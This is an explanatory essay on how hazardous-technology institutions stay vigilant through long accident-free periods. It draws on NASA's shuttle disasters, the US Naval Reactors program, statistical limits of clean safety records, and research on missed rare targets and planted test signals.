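# How Institutions Stay Vigilant Through Long Periods Without Accidents

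## Why vigilance fades when nothing goes wrong

Nuclear regulators, dam inspectors, aviation safety offices and the intelligence units that watch for surprise attack do most of their work in years when the rare disasters they guard against don't happen. Accident researchers have described a recurring pattern in such institutions. After a disaster, prevention gets more money and attention. Then, as years pass without another, experienced staff leave, budgets shrink, and inspectors keep performing checks that no longer find much. Anyone who wants to govern advanced artificial intelligence faces the same problem, because the worst accidents people fear have not happened and the safeguards may have to last a long time without one.

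Here, a quiet period means a stretch of years in which the disaster an institution exists to prevent does not happen. Vigilance means continuing to look for signs of danger and act on them, whether or not anything has gone wrong lately. A near miss is an event that could have become an accident but did not.

The organisational psychologist Karl Weick gave the best-known description of the problem when he called safety a "dynamic non-event". In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Karlene Roberts recounts that she and two colleagues at Berkeley began studying high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous systems with few serious failures, in the mid-1980s, and that Weick soon joined them. His early examples came from air traffic control and NASA, according to *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability* (2019), PSNet's summary of one of his articles.

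Safety is a non-event because success means that no accident happens. It is dynamic because conditions keep changing, and people have to keep adjusting to hold the outcome steady. When a runway closes while a pilot climbs late and the wind shifts, an air traffic controller may issue dozens of corrections in an hour. At the end of the shift, the log shows no collision, as it would for a careless controller who had been lucky.

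### What a clean record can prove

Statisticians have a simple way to measure how little a clean log proves. Suppose that an institution goes through *n* trials (flights, operations, or years), that each carries the same chance *p* of disaster, and that the trials do not affect one another. The chance of no disaster in all of them is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest risk still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5 per cent:

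(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three. After *n* trials without a disaster, one can be 95 per cent confident only that the risk per trial is below about 3/n. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) traces the rule to articles of the early 1980s, one of which used the example of an airline that had never had a fatality. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths.

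Thirty years without an accident suggest only that the annual risk of one is probably below about 10 per cent, and a risk near that limit would be far too high for a reactor meltdown. It would take 300 such years to bring the limit down to 1 per cent. NASA had flown the space shuttle 24 times without losing one before the Challenger accident of 1986, but that record could not rule out a risk of about 12 per cent per flight.

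Comparing institutions with different risks makes the same point from the other side.

| True risk per year | Chance of 10 quiet years | Chance of 30 quiet years | Chance of 100 quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 97% | 90% |
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 3% | 74% | 40% | 5% |
| 10% | 35% | 4% | under 0.01% |

An operator with a 1 per cent yearly risk of an accident has a 74 per cent chance of going thirty years without one. An operator with a 3 per cent yearly risk is three times as dangerous, yet still has a 40 per cent chance. An observer who at first thought it equally likely that he was watching either one would, after thirty years without an accident, put the odds at roughly 65 to 35 that it was the safer one. Each quiet year raises those odds by about 2 per cent. One accident triples the odds that it is the riskier operator, which cancels about 54 quiet years.

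The rule gives only an upper bound on risk, and Winkler and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate. In their main example, a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging has caused no serious reaction in 167 patients, so the rule gives an upper bound of 1.8 per cent. But doctors already know that the old agent harmed about 15 patients in 10,000. From that knowledge, Winkler and colleagues put the new agent's risk at 0.15 per cent before seeing the 167 patients, with a 95 per cent bound of 0.75 per cent. The clean record cut both figures about sevenfold, to a best estimate of 0.022 per cent and a bound of 0.11 per cent. The rule's bound, which ignores the earlier knowledge, is some sixteen times higher. An institution that wants to know whether it is safe also has to look at tests, component failures and near misses, because the absence of disasters alone would take too long to show it.

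The formula holds only if the risk stays the same from year to year. If an operator has been cutting inspections, its first twenty clean years are poor evidence of its current risk. People also miss a larger share of the targets they search for when those targets are rare.

### Prevention earns no credit

Weak evidence matters more because the people in charge can usually see what prevention costs but not what it averted, so they have little reason to keep paying for it. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) takes its title from a remark by an engineer at a car company. It draws on more than a dozen case studies, in industries including semiconductors, chemicals, oil and cars, to model how able managers come to give too few resources to the work that prevents failures.

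In the model, output depends on how many hours people work and on the capability of the process, meaning how much a good hour's work yields. Maintenance, training and problem-solving build up capability, while wear, staff turnover and obsolescence reduce it. A manager who misses a target can invest in capability or press people to work harder. Investment takes hours away from production at first and raises output only after a few months for a simple process, or several years for a complex one such as product development. Pressure raises output immediately. When staff have no spare hours left, they find more by skipping maintenance and training, and output still rises because a machine does not usually break on the day someone fails to service it. Repenning and Sterman call the delay before capability falls a "grace period". When capability does fall, the manager misses the target again and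 applies more pressure, which leaves even less time for upkeep, in a spiral called the capability trap.

Managers who push for more output tend to learn the wrong lesson. Repenning and Sterman imagine a team that must find six more productive hours per person each week. Under pressure from above, workers gain two hours by shortening their breaks and quietly take the other four from training and improvement. The manager sees the six extra hours and concludes that people had been slacking, which overstates the effect of the pressure by a factor of three. Promotion compounds the error because firms reward people who rescue failing projects. Over time these people fill the senior ranks and favour others like themselves.

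None of these cases concerned the prevention of disasters. *The Capability Trap*, a later conference abstract, suggests that the idea also applies to the fatal collapse of the I-35 bridge between Minneapolis and St Paul, but does not test this. The trap may well be deeper where the feared event is rare. In a factory, neglect eventually causes scrap and stoppages, which a careful manager might trace back to it. An institution that guards against an event with a 1 per cent yearly chance will usually see no disaster either before or after a cut, and the grace period can outlast the career of whoever made the cut. Where the institution has no production targets of its own, the pressure reaches it through its funder, as when pandemic budgets rise after an outbreak and then fall.

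### Standards that move

Skilled engineers with damaged parts in front of them judged the damage acceptable, and lost funding does not explain why. The best-documented case is the space shuttle. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven crew died. Hot gas had escaped past the O-rings, the rubber seals between segments of the solid rocket boosters. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers at the booster's maker, Morton Thiokol, had advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and the shuttle lifted off at 36°F (2°C).

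People can come to accept repeated departures from a standard when nothing bad follows. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She had expected to find misconduct in the archives, but found that NASA had followed its own procedures. Erosion of the shuttle's O-rings first appeared on the second flight. Each time it recurred, engineers acknowledged a possible danger, reviewed the evidence and formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again. Each review compared new damage with what the previous one had accepted, so the standard loosened gradually without anyone deciding to loosen it.

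The pattern of warnings made the shuttle's flaws easier to accept. Vaughan's later chapter *System Effects* sorts these warnings into three types. Some were mixed, because a flight with little or no erosion would follow one with bad erosion, and engineers concluded that their fix had worked. Others were weak, because they arose in conditions so unusual that a repeat seemed unlikely. Others became routine, and frequent damage began to look like the machine's normal behaviour. Every safe return strengthened the belief that the flaw was tolerable. NASA did ground the shuttle for plainly dangerous problems, such as a cracked fuel duct, but its vigilance failed on ambiguous faults that the shuttle had so far survived.

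The same sequence happened again seventeen years later. Foam insulation broke off Columbia's fuel tank at launch in 2003 and struck the left wing, and the shuttle disintegrated on re-entry, killing another seven people. Designers had planned from the start to replace damaged heat tiles, so when foam marked the tiles on the first flight in 1981, engineers treated the damage as a maintenance issue. Engineers had written worried memos about the O-rings before Challenger, but they left no similar record of concern about the foam.

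As part of its reforms after 1986, NASA brought astronauts into management, tracked anomalies in new databases and created a headquarters safety office. But that office never received the direct authority over all safety work that the official commission had recommended, and the safety offices at NASA's centres still got their money from the activities they oversaw. NASA added safety staff at first, then cut them when budgets tightened. The run of successful missions made the cuts easier to justify.

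Vaughan resists attributing this decline to forgetting, though she grants that nobody can know how far attention simply waned. She argues that the White House and Congress set NASA's budgets and schedules, and that an explanation based on fading memory overlooks this constant pressure. If she is right, reminding staff of past accidents will do little unless something also restrains the people who control the money. Her evidence comes from one agency and two disasters whose outcomes she knew, and she concedes that hindsight hides any accidents the post-Challenger reforms prevented. She also notes that researchers know less about organisations that began a similar decline and reversed it.

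### A test on drug companies

Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, developed a theory from material on NASA's two shuttle accidents and tested it on pharmaceutical firms that introduced approved drugs in the United States between 1997 and 2004. They propose that a serious error makes a firm focus more on safety and less on other aims, such as efficiency or innovation, but that this effect weakens with time, the firm returns to its other aims, and further errors follow.

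*On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (UT Austin News, 2016) reports that 48 of 146 firms suffered a serious error, such as the withdrawal of a drug for safety reasons, a refusal of approval by the Food and Drug Administration, or a new boxed warning on a label. Afterwards, those firms applied for significantly fewer patents, while their drug testing and their scientific articles linked to new clinical trials increased. This caution then declined. Polidoro said that no data point in the sample supported the idea that a firm could be equally good at both kinds of goal.

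The result fits the theory, but it also has other possible explanations. A firm whose drug has just failed may have to run more trials for the regulator, and testing may later drop because those trials are finished rather than because the firm has grown careless. Patent applications may fall because the failure cost money. Errors are not randomly distributed across firms, and counts of patents and articles measure where effort goes, not directly how safe the products are. The paper's suggested causes of forgetting include staff turnover, new leadership, investor pressure and complacency, but the counts cannot distinguish between them. A third of the firms had a serious error within eight years, so the study provides little evidence about institutions that go forty years without one.

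*A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors*, by Liu and Triantis, presents a simulation based on this work but adds no new data. In the simulation, the firms that attend most closely to safety make fewer errors and so accumulate less knowledge from failure. The paper also cites earlier research on orbital launches, which found that lessons from failure decay more slowly than lessons from success. Together, these results suggest that a well-run institution in a quiet period may be relying on lessons from success, which fade faster.

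### Four questions for any safeguard

Institutions have tried many ways to stay vigilant through quiet periods, including drills, outside inspectors, reserved budgets and insurers owned by the firms they insure. The causes of decay described above suggest four questions to ask about each.

A safeguard that competes with production for the same money every year will tend to lose funding in years without accidents. NASA's centre safety offices are an example of the problems that arise when the activity being overseen controls the overseer's budget.

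Officials usually weaken a safety body by cutting its staff, handing its work to contractors or leaving posts empty, rather than by abolishing it outright. A safeguard is more likely to last if the people who gain from weakening it cannot do so alone, or cannot do so unnoticed.

Thirty years without an accident barely distinguish a careful operator from one three times as dangerous, so a useful mechanism for maintaining vigilance has to produce other evidence, such as faults found, failed drills, and reported near misses. The most valuable evidence comes from precursors, which are near misses or failures that form part of a known path to an accident, because analysts can estimate how dangerous each one was.

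Vigilance can turn into ritual compliance, in which people keep going through the motions of a required check after it has stopped finding problems. NASA's Flight Readiness Review had four tiers, invited challenge and was open to all. But its senior members relied on the project groups for engineering analysis, and launch after launch they passed along the groups' judgement that it was safe to fly with the O-ring erosion. Staff who had followed every rule believed they had done everything possible for the safety of the mission.

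## Chronic unease and the US Naval Reactors program

NASA's staff followed the rules and still lost sight of the danger. They lacked what safety researchers call chronic unease, a lasting wariness in managers and staff who do not take a clean record as proof of safety. Some companies in hazardous industries now try to cultivate it in their managers. The US Navy's nuclear propulsion program, usually called Naval Reactors, began decades before the term existed. It relies on letters, examinations and inspections that continue whether or not anyone feels uneasy.

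### Unease as a state of mind

The psychologist James Reason introduced the term "chronic unease" in 1997 as the opposite of complacency. He worried that where accidents are rare, people "forget to be afraid". Flin, in *Enhancing Safety Performance*, links the idea to Weick, who wrote in 1987 about the structural failure of a Norwegian drilling rig. Weick thought reliability required a "chronic suspicion that small deviations may enlarge".

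In *Chronic unease for safety in managers*, Fruhen, Flin and McLeod (2014) searched for articles that used the term "chronic unease", found descriptions of it in only nine, and sorted these into five components. Pessimism is a readiness to expect failures, and propensity to worry is a tendency to react emotionally to the thought of them. Vigilance, in the narrow psychological sense used here, is the ability to stay alert to signals over long periods. Requisite imagination is the ability to picture how things could go wrong, and flexible thinking is the habit of looking at a problem from several angles before settling on an answer. The first two are personality traits, which a company may have to hire for, and the other three are mental abilities, which it can probably train.

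In *'Chronic unease' for safety in senior managers*, Fruhen and Flin (2016) interviewed 27 senior managers in the energy sector. Flexible thinking came up most often, followed by pessimism, worry, vigilance and requisite imagination. The managers thought unease improved safety, but they described mixed effects on their teams and harmful effects on the business and themselves.

These interviews show what managers believe about their own worrying. Nobody compared accident rates at sites run by worriers and by calmer people, and how often a theme comes up does not show how much it matters. The oil and gas company that sponsored the group's research on managers already taught its operating staff a version of the idea. The most useful finding may be the strain on the managers themselves. If unease wears them down and seems to hurt the business, they have reasons to let it go, and their employers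 have reasons to promote people who worry less.

A larger study, *Nip it in the bud* (Li, Yang and Ye, 2025), followed 961 Chinese high-speed rail staff in 137 workgroups. Staff first rated how much their leaders directed their attention to possible future threats. Three weeks later they reported how much safety knowledge they shared with colleagues, and three weeks after that the railway bureau supplied their safety scores. Staff with more vigilant leaders tended to share more knowledge and have better scores, and the link was stronger among staff who were more attentive to detail and change. But the study shows only an association in one industry. The bureau also calculated the scores by deducting points for breaches of procedure, so a high score means that a driver followed the rules, as NASA's staff also did.

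### Keeping bad news moving

Admiral Hyman Rickover founded Naval Reactors in 1948 and ran it for 34 years. It belongs to both the Navy and the Department of Energy, and it is responsible for every American naval reactor from design to disposal. The fullest public account of its methods is NASA (2003), which came out of a study of practices NASA could adopt. The shuttle Columbia was lost halfway through that study. The Naval Reactors director of reactor safety helped write the description of the program and signed to confirm its accuracy, so it is a better guide to how the program is meant to work than to how often it falls short.

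A four-star admiral directs the program for eight years, the longest fixed term in the US military. President Reagan set the term by executive order when Rickover retired, and Congress later wrote it into law. An admiral who must stay that long is more likely to still be in the job when the effects of his own neglect appear. Rickover made the same argument about every job in a 1979 article, reprinted in Yang's *Nine Rules for Managing Humans Managing Nuclear Reactors*. He wrote that people who treat a post as a stepping stone neglect its long-term interests, and that their subordinates notice and stop caring too.

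Naval Reactors headquarters had about 380 staff in 2003, about 300 of them engineers. Twenty-five section heads reported directly to the director, generally with no more than two technical levels below them. The sections' responsibilities overlap on purpose, so if a pump malfunctions, the component section, the fluid systems section and the project officer for that ship all have to deal with it. Headquarters staff wear civilian clothes so that junior officers can challenge senior ones on technical matters.

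Much of the bad news reaches the program's director by letter. The heads of the field offices in its laboratories and shipyards write every two weeks, as do the general managers of its main contractors. Many of the managers below them write every four weeks. The captain of a nuclear-powered ship writes every quarter, or every month while the ship is in maintenance. Rickover wanted these reports to set out in plain English what problems the writer had found, what he was doing about them and what help he needed. He dismissed "management information systems" as a way for managers to avoid the drudgery of finding out for themselves. When a contractor and the field office that oversees it both write about the same site, neither can safely leave out a problem that the other may report.

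The director also receives a pink copy of each letter a headquarters engineer prepares, and he can hold the letter back until the engineer answers his questions. Other sections must agree before it goes out. An engineer who still objects after discussion writes a dissent, and the director either decides or orders more study. Admiral Frank Bowman, the director in 2003, said he was uncomfortable when he heard no differing opinions on an important decision.

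Most ships give all their nuclear operators a written examination at least once a month, and every operator must requalify every two years. The captain, the executive officer and the engineering officer are exempt, but they run the training and teach much of it. Once a year, a board of four to seven people, including one or two officers who have commanded ships, spends two or three days aboard. Its members give the whole engineering department a written examination, question selected sailors, read the records and watch the crew respond to simulated emergencies. They report both to the ship's superiors and to Naval Reactors.

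Every two years about 20 senior people from headquarters evaluate each shipyard that does nuclear work and each training site. The site must first write an honest assessment of its own weaknesses, and the local field office writes a separate one. The visiting team then compares both with its own inspection. If the site missed a problem, the team criticises it for the omission and examines whether its managers can judge their own work. Reporting that all is well is therefore risky for a site. The engineers who wrote the requirements also go on these visits, so they see which of their rules people follow and which do not work. These arrangements are the program's main protection against ritual compliance.

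The program also limits what its contractors can gain by not reporting problems. It pays the firms that run its laboratories their costs plus a fixed fee, with no bonuses. Shipbuilders, however, can gain or lose money depending on cost and schedule. The program posts about 6 to 20 of its own staff at each shipyard, who inspect work unannounced on any shift and can stop it if they think it is unsafe.

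Naval Reactors has had no reactor accident of its own to learn from, so its staff study those at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the Army's SL-1 reactor. Since 1996 the Knolls laboratory, one of two in the program, has also run a three-hour seminar on the Challenger accident, based partly on Vaughan's book. An engineer explains how the O-rings failed and who decided what before the launch, and the audience then discusses why managers must seek out minority opinions. More than 5,000 people had taken the seminar by May 2003, when 15 senior NASA managers sat in on the 143rd session, three and a half months after the loss of Columbia. NASA had no comparable recurring training for its program managers.

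### One loose wire

In 1991 auditors from the General Accounting Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, read more than 1,700 of the 12,000 event reports written at the program's nine land-based reactors since they first started up. Most were about things like blown fuses, mistakes during training and loose wire connections.

Suppose the wire triggers an alarm. The program allows only alarms that need a response from an operator, and its plants do not normally run with any of them uncorrected. At Three Mile Island, more than 50 alarms were active before the accident began, so operators could learn little from one more. On the submarine, the sailor on watch notices the new alarm, and if he cannot clear it, the captain has to be told.

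Officers then gather everyone involved for a meeting, which the program calls a critique, to establish what happened without assigning blame and to agree on an immediate fix. They sort the causes into four kinds: procedures, material, personnel and design. More than one may apply. For example, if a technician left the connection loose because the written procedure did not say how tight to make it, the crew has to correct both the connection and the procedure.

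Who is told about a problem depends on its place in a pyramid with a reactor accident at the peak. Incidents, which are first-order problems, come just below, followed by near misses and then ordinary deficiencies. The captain must report a first-order problem directly to the director in writing. Near misses typically get a formal management review. The loose wire is probably a deficiency. If it made equipment depart from its expected performance, the ship still reports it to headquarters, with a copy for the director. Reports of anything smaller stay on board, but the crew must still analyse the problem.

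Headquarters engineers check whether the ship's proposed correction would stop the fault from recurring, and they send the report to other parts of the program so that they can look for the same fault. The crew follows a written repair procedure with quality checks and tests the equipment before using it again. Someone tracks the correction, and the program closes the matter only after checking whether it worked. At the next annual examination, the board reads the ship's critiques to see how well the crew finds its own mistakes. If the fault lies in the design, the engineers can change the technical requirements so that the next class of ships includes the correction.

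Engineers respond faster to more worrying faults. When a problem appeared in one circuit in 2003, they worked on it for about 36 hours, restricted how crews could operate the plant, and then put in overtime to develop a permanent fix that made the restriction unnecessary.

Future captains learn why small problems matter from two lectures. One instructor talks about megacuries of radioactivity and a second talks about picocuries, a unit 10^18 times smaller, to show how a small problem left alone becomes unmanageable. The argument holds only if the small problems can lead to the large one. A speaker from the program told a Naval Submarine League symposium in 2011 that BP and its regulator had tracked injuries to individual workers before the Deepwater Horizon blowout and wrongly concluded from low injury rates that the drilling was safe. Counting trivial faults can falsely reassure people in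 the same way unless someone also asks which faults are precursors to a serious accident.

### What 7,600 reactor-years can show

Naval Reactors' *Gray Book 2025* (2025) reports more than 7,600 reactor-years of operation and 97 reactors in service at the end of 2024. A slightly later program description, printed in The Canadian Record's *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief After 25 Years*, puts the total at more than 7,700 reactor-years. If no accidents occurred in that time, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit on the accident rate of about 1 in 2,500 reactor-years.

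For a fleet of 97 reactors, that limit still allows a 3.8 per cent chance of an accident each year, or about one every 26 years. The calculation treats all reactor-years as alike, although the program had built 27 plant designs by 2003. The roughly 2,200 reactor-years since then, taken alone, support a limit of only about 1 in 730, which would allow an accident in the fleet every seven or eight years. Two decades without an accident are therefore weak evidence of whether the program is still as careful as it was in 2003.

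The program's reports and inspections provide more frequent evidence. In the early 1990s, congressional auditors spent 14 months at its laboratories and land-based sites with free access to staff and records. They counted 919 formal audits by field offices at the laboratories over three years, and 199 reports of radiological deficiencies from one laboratory in one month. Almost all the deficiencies were minor, and the auditors took the numbers as a sign of thoroughness. The auditors themselves reported no significant deficiencies.

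People could also report many minor findings on forms because headquarters expects them. The auditors' search is better evidence against that explanation, because outsiders looked for serious problems that insiders had missed and found none. But the search took place more than thirty years ago and did not cover the ships. Examinations and inspection records also depend on the honesty of the people who complete them, and neither the number of audits nor the absence of accidents measures that.

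The program's record also depends on the definition of an accident. The submarine USS Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. According to the speaker at the Naval Submarine League symposium, a joint in a seawater pipe probably failed near the boat's maximum depth, and the spray shorted electrical equipment and shut down the reactor. The crew could not restore propulsion quickly, and the system for blowing water out of the ballast tanks also failed. The sinking does not count against the program's record because no reactor was damaged, but the loss of reactor power helped sink the boat.

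The loss of Thresher also exposed uncorrected lapses. The shipyard had fitted strainers in the ballast system on its own initiative, and ice probably blocked them. Joints similar to Thresher's had already failed on other submarines, and a new ultrasonic test had found numerous faults in Thresher's own. These weaknesses were considered together only after the crew had died, when a court of inquiry examined the sinking. The Navy then created SUBSAFE, a separate safety program for submarine hulls and seawater systems.

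### A program that polices itself

Naval Reactors sets the requirements for its plants, approves their designs, oversees their construction and operation, and checks compliance. This contradicts the usual advice to make an independent body responsible for safety, and the program is proud of the difference. In *Technical Culture & Safety*, a set of Naval Reactors slides, Mosquera (2004) argues that a safety mentality should pervade an organisation and not be mainly the business of an oversight group. The program does have a reactor safety section that manages no plant equipment, but the section has no veto, and the director settles its disputes with other sections.

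Naval Reactors has few outside checks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian reactors, and its advisory committee review new naval designs. Congressional auditors visit occasionally. Most other scrutiny comes from people who ultimately answer to the program's director.

The main argument for this arrangement is that it keeps reviewers' technical knowledge current. A NASA team ranked forms of review by independence, from 0 for staff who check a project and report to its manager, to 5 for a body that another organisation both pays and directs. It noted that more independent reviewers often have less current knowledge of the subject, and said that combining independence with current knowledge was desirable but hard to achieve. In offshore drilling, according to the speaker at the 2011 symposium, the federal regulator's engineers fell behind as the industry moved into deep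 water, so the regulator came to depend on the oil companies' technical judgements.

Naval Reactors tries to get some of the benefits of independence without the ignorance that can come with it. Each laboratory must submit its technical recommendations without first getting headquarters' agreement, and one laboratory can review the other's work. Field office staff work for headquarters, so a shipyard cannot promote or dismiss them. The annual examiners do not serve on the ships they examine. To a ship's crew, the program looks rather like an outside inspectorate.

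Nobody is in the same position with respect to the program as a whole. If the director and his section heads gradually lowered their standards together, as NASA's reviewers did with the O-rings, few outsiders would be able to see it. The program classifies most of its technical requirements, so the public cannot compare this year's with those of twenty years ago.

Naval Reactors has fewer reasons to lower its standards than a commercial company would. The Navy is its only customer, its two laboratories work for nobody else, and no commercial rival could win business by working faster or more cheaply. Navy crews also live beside the reactors for two or three years at a time. Naval Reactors attributes the welcome that nuclear-powered warships receive in more than 150 foreign ports to the program's reliability. A serious accident could put that access at risk, which gives the Navy a reason to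 keep paying for safety in years when nothing happens. Money is still a constraint, and program officials told a federal nuclear safety board in 2003 that they too felt pressure to do more with less.

The program has not always chosen the most cautious option, either. Its first prototype reactor had so many safety interlocks that it kept shutting down, and Rickover disabled some to keep it running.

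### Culture, design and people

People close to the program usually credit its record to culture. The American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026) attributes it to Rickover's philosophy of technical excellence and personal responsibility. The current director, Houston (2026), credited rigorous principles and standards in a statement to a Senate subcommittee considering his budget. Neither compares the program with one that had accidents despite holding the same values, or with one that avoided accidents without them.

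Design offers a more concrete explanation. Naval reactors have large safety margins, tend to regulate themselves and fail slowly, so a fault is unlikely to cause major damage before the crew can respond. NASA contrasted this with the shuttle and with submarines as a whole, where failures can quickly become catastrophes. Slow failure also makes vigilance more effective, because the crew can notice early signs of trouble and has time to act on them.

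The program is also conservative about change. Its engineers keep existing designs and procedures unless a new one offers a clear benefit. They set requirements that a builder can meet and refuse exceptions by default. NASA set more ambitious goals for the shuttle, expected some parts to miss them and had the program manager sign a waiver for each departure. When many waivers are already on file, another attracts little attention, which is how normalisation of deviance can take hold. If a Naval Reactors requirement proves too strict, the engineers usually rewrite it. This can still loosen a standard, but several sections have to agree to the change in writing.

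Selection matters too. Senior engineers interview every officer who applies to operate a reactor, and then the director personally interviews each one and decides whom to accept. Headquarters recruits mostly new graduates, sends them to a six-month reactor course, and after five years invites the best to stay. The headquarters staff can therefore understand a technical letter and notice what is missing from it. An organisation that required similar letters but lacked such staff might receive many that nobody could judge.

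No one can separate these causes properly, because the program has applied all of them together for decades and has no accidents to compare. Thresher's nuclear officers had come through Rickover's selection, but its seawater pipes and ballast system lacked the strict control over design and materials that he demanded for reactors, and careful people were not enough to save the boat. One sinking is thin evidence, and seawater at depth is a different hazard from a reactor. Still, the loss suggests that conservative design and strict control of changes deserve more credit than they usually get, and that the unease of the people on board deserves somewhat less.

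### Copying the program

Naval Reactors' own staff have disagreed about how far its methods apply elsewhere. When the program's deputy director testified before the safety board in 2003, he began by warning that the lessons might not transfer to organisations with different missions, cultures, leadership or experience. A year later Mosquera claimed that the central lesson, making safety part of each worker's daily job, applied to other complex and unforgiving technologies. Rickover doubted that anyone could learn management from an article. When a senior officer about to take over a federal agency asked him for half an hour of advice, Rickover replied that the officer could not learn to be king in that time.

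NASA's team wanted to borrow only parts of the Naval Reactors arrangement, namely the recurrent training and the practice of naming an expert for each critical manufacturing process. On oversight it departed from the Naval Reactors approach and proposed stronger independent engineering and safety organisations, with SUBSAFE as a model. That was sensible because NASA's program managers could trade safety against cost and schedule.

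An organisation with competitors could still require several people at each site to report problems plainly, mark down self-assessments that miss faults, and teach its staff about disasters in other industries. It would need competent people to read the reports and a chief who wants bad news. Fixed fees without bonuses are harder to copy, because they require a customer who will pay for careful work when a rival offers to do it faster. The eight-year term depends on a legislature, and a company's board could shorten a similar term for its safety chief whenever it became inconvenient.

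## Drills, exercises and planted test signals

Naval Reactors' crew examinations are easier for other organisations to copy than its contracts or its director's long tenure. A simulated emergency gives people a chance to fail, which they rarely get in a quiet period.

For an exercise to stand in for a real accident, its organisers must write a scenario in which the feared event starts to happen and keep the details from the people who will respond. Otherwise it tests only how well those people remember the scenario, not whether they can notice the trouble and work out what it is. An observer who is not responsible for their performance must record what goes wrong. Because the exercise only identifies faults, managers must then assign each one to someone to correct, and a later exercise must test whether the correction worked.

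Full-scale exercises are hard to study because each one is different and there are few real disasters to compare them with. The cleanest evidence comes from a much simpler kind of exercise, the planted test signal, which is a false target hidden among real work to see whether the worker notices it.

### Why people miss rare targets

Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues asked volunteers to search simulated images of baggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 per cent of the images did, as Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) recount in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Trained radiologists and airport security officers are also prone to this low-prevalence effect.

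A searcher can reduce her misses by getting better at telling targets from everything else. She can also do it just by saying "yes" more often, which produces more false alarms. Signal detection theory separates the two. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well she can tell a target from a harmless image, and her criterion is the amount of evidence she needs before she says "yes". If H is the share of targets she reports, F is the share of harmless images she reports, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, then

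d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Suppose a screener finds 70 per cent of weapons and wrongly stops 2 per cent of harmless bags, which makes d′ about 2.6. If she lowers her criterion and her d′ stays the same, she might find 80 per cent of weapons, but she would then stop about 4 per cent of harmless bags. In 10,000 bags, ten of them containing weapons, she would find one more weapon and cause about 210 more hand searches. An airport might well accept the extra searches, but it should know about them.

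Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. When targets were rare, searchers became much less willing to say "yes", by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets barely changed. The true shift in willingness is probably smaller, because larger studies found smaller shifts. The analysis included fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified, because the rest lacked the necessary data. It found no reliable difference between professionals and novices.

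The shift was larger in studies that told searchers after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that nothing was there, so people learn to expect no target. Feedback after a whole block of images had no clear effect, but all the evidence on that came from a single publication.

An institution in a quiet period may be in a similar position. Each uneventful year, its staff correctly learn that there was nothing to find, and they may become slower to raise an alarm even if they can recognise danger as well as ever. In that case, more training in recognising danger would do little good. The comparison is loose, because a volunteer judges hundreds of images in a session and a safety regulator may judge a few hard cases a year.

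### Making rare targets seem common

Wolfe's group tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to respond more slowly. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets raised detection of the rare ones, according to Peltier and Becker (2017) in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an experiment in which volunteers searched 1,000 simulated X-ray images of luggage, 2 per cent of which contained a target, without feedback. The experimenters inserted among them ten bursts of 40 images, half of which contained a target, and gave feedback on these. The volunteers missed no more targets in the long stretches than in the bursts. Feedback helped because it came only where targets were common. But false alarms rose, and sensitivity stayed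 about the same. Two later studies, one of cytologists screening for cervical cancer and one of baggage screeners, found that bursts did improve sensitivity. The effect wears off within a few dozen images, so an employer would have to keep repeating the bursts.

Misleading people about their own performance also shifts the criterion. Kunar and colleagues showed volunteers 500 mammograms, 20 of which had a cancer added. After each block, they told one group that it was missing about 40 per cent of the cancers and that most people missed 20 per cent. This group missed fewer cancers than a group without feedback, but it raised more false alarms and its sensitivity was no better. In a second experiment, volunteers received false feedback about both kinds of error. Their misses did not fall, and their false alarms still rose. A hospital could hardly keep up such a deception for long. Stressing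 the medical importance of the task requires no deception, and volunteers missed fewer cancers when the experimenters did this in another of the experiments.

Chen and Howe hoped that planted targets could improve breast screening in the Australian state of Victoria, where two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. In their two laboratory experiments, only one volunteer read each test image, and the volunteers used the time saved to read extra images that always contained a target. This raised the share of images with targets from 4 to 44 per cent. The volunteers knew about the extra images, as radiologists would have to. They looked for letters in one experiment and for blurred discs resembling tumours in the other.

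The planted images made the volunteers more willing to report a target. Both hits and false alarms rose with the discs. Neither experiment gave convincing evidence of better sensitivity than double reading, and Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. However, each experiment had only 14 first readers, so a modest improvement could have gone undetected.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues reported a more encouraging result in January 2026, in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. They scattered 50 test images, or probes, among the ordinary ones. Each probe contained a known target, and in most of the experiments the volunteers saw afterwards where it had been. In the fourth experiment, volunteers found 74.4 per cent of the rare targets with probes and 68.7 per cent without them, while false alarms stayed below 1.8 per cent. Half of the volunteers in that experiment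 got no feedback on the probes. They still improved, but only on the target that appeared most often in the probes.

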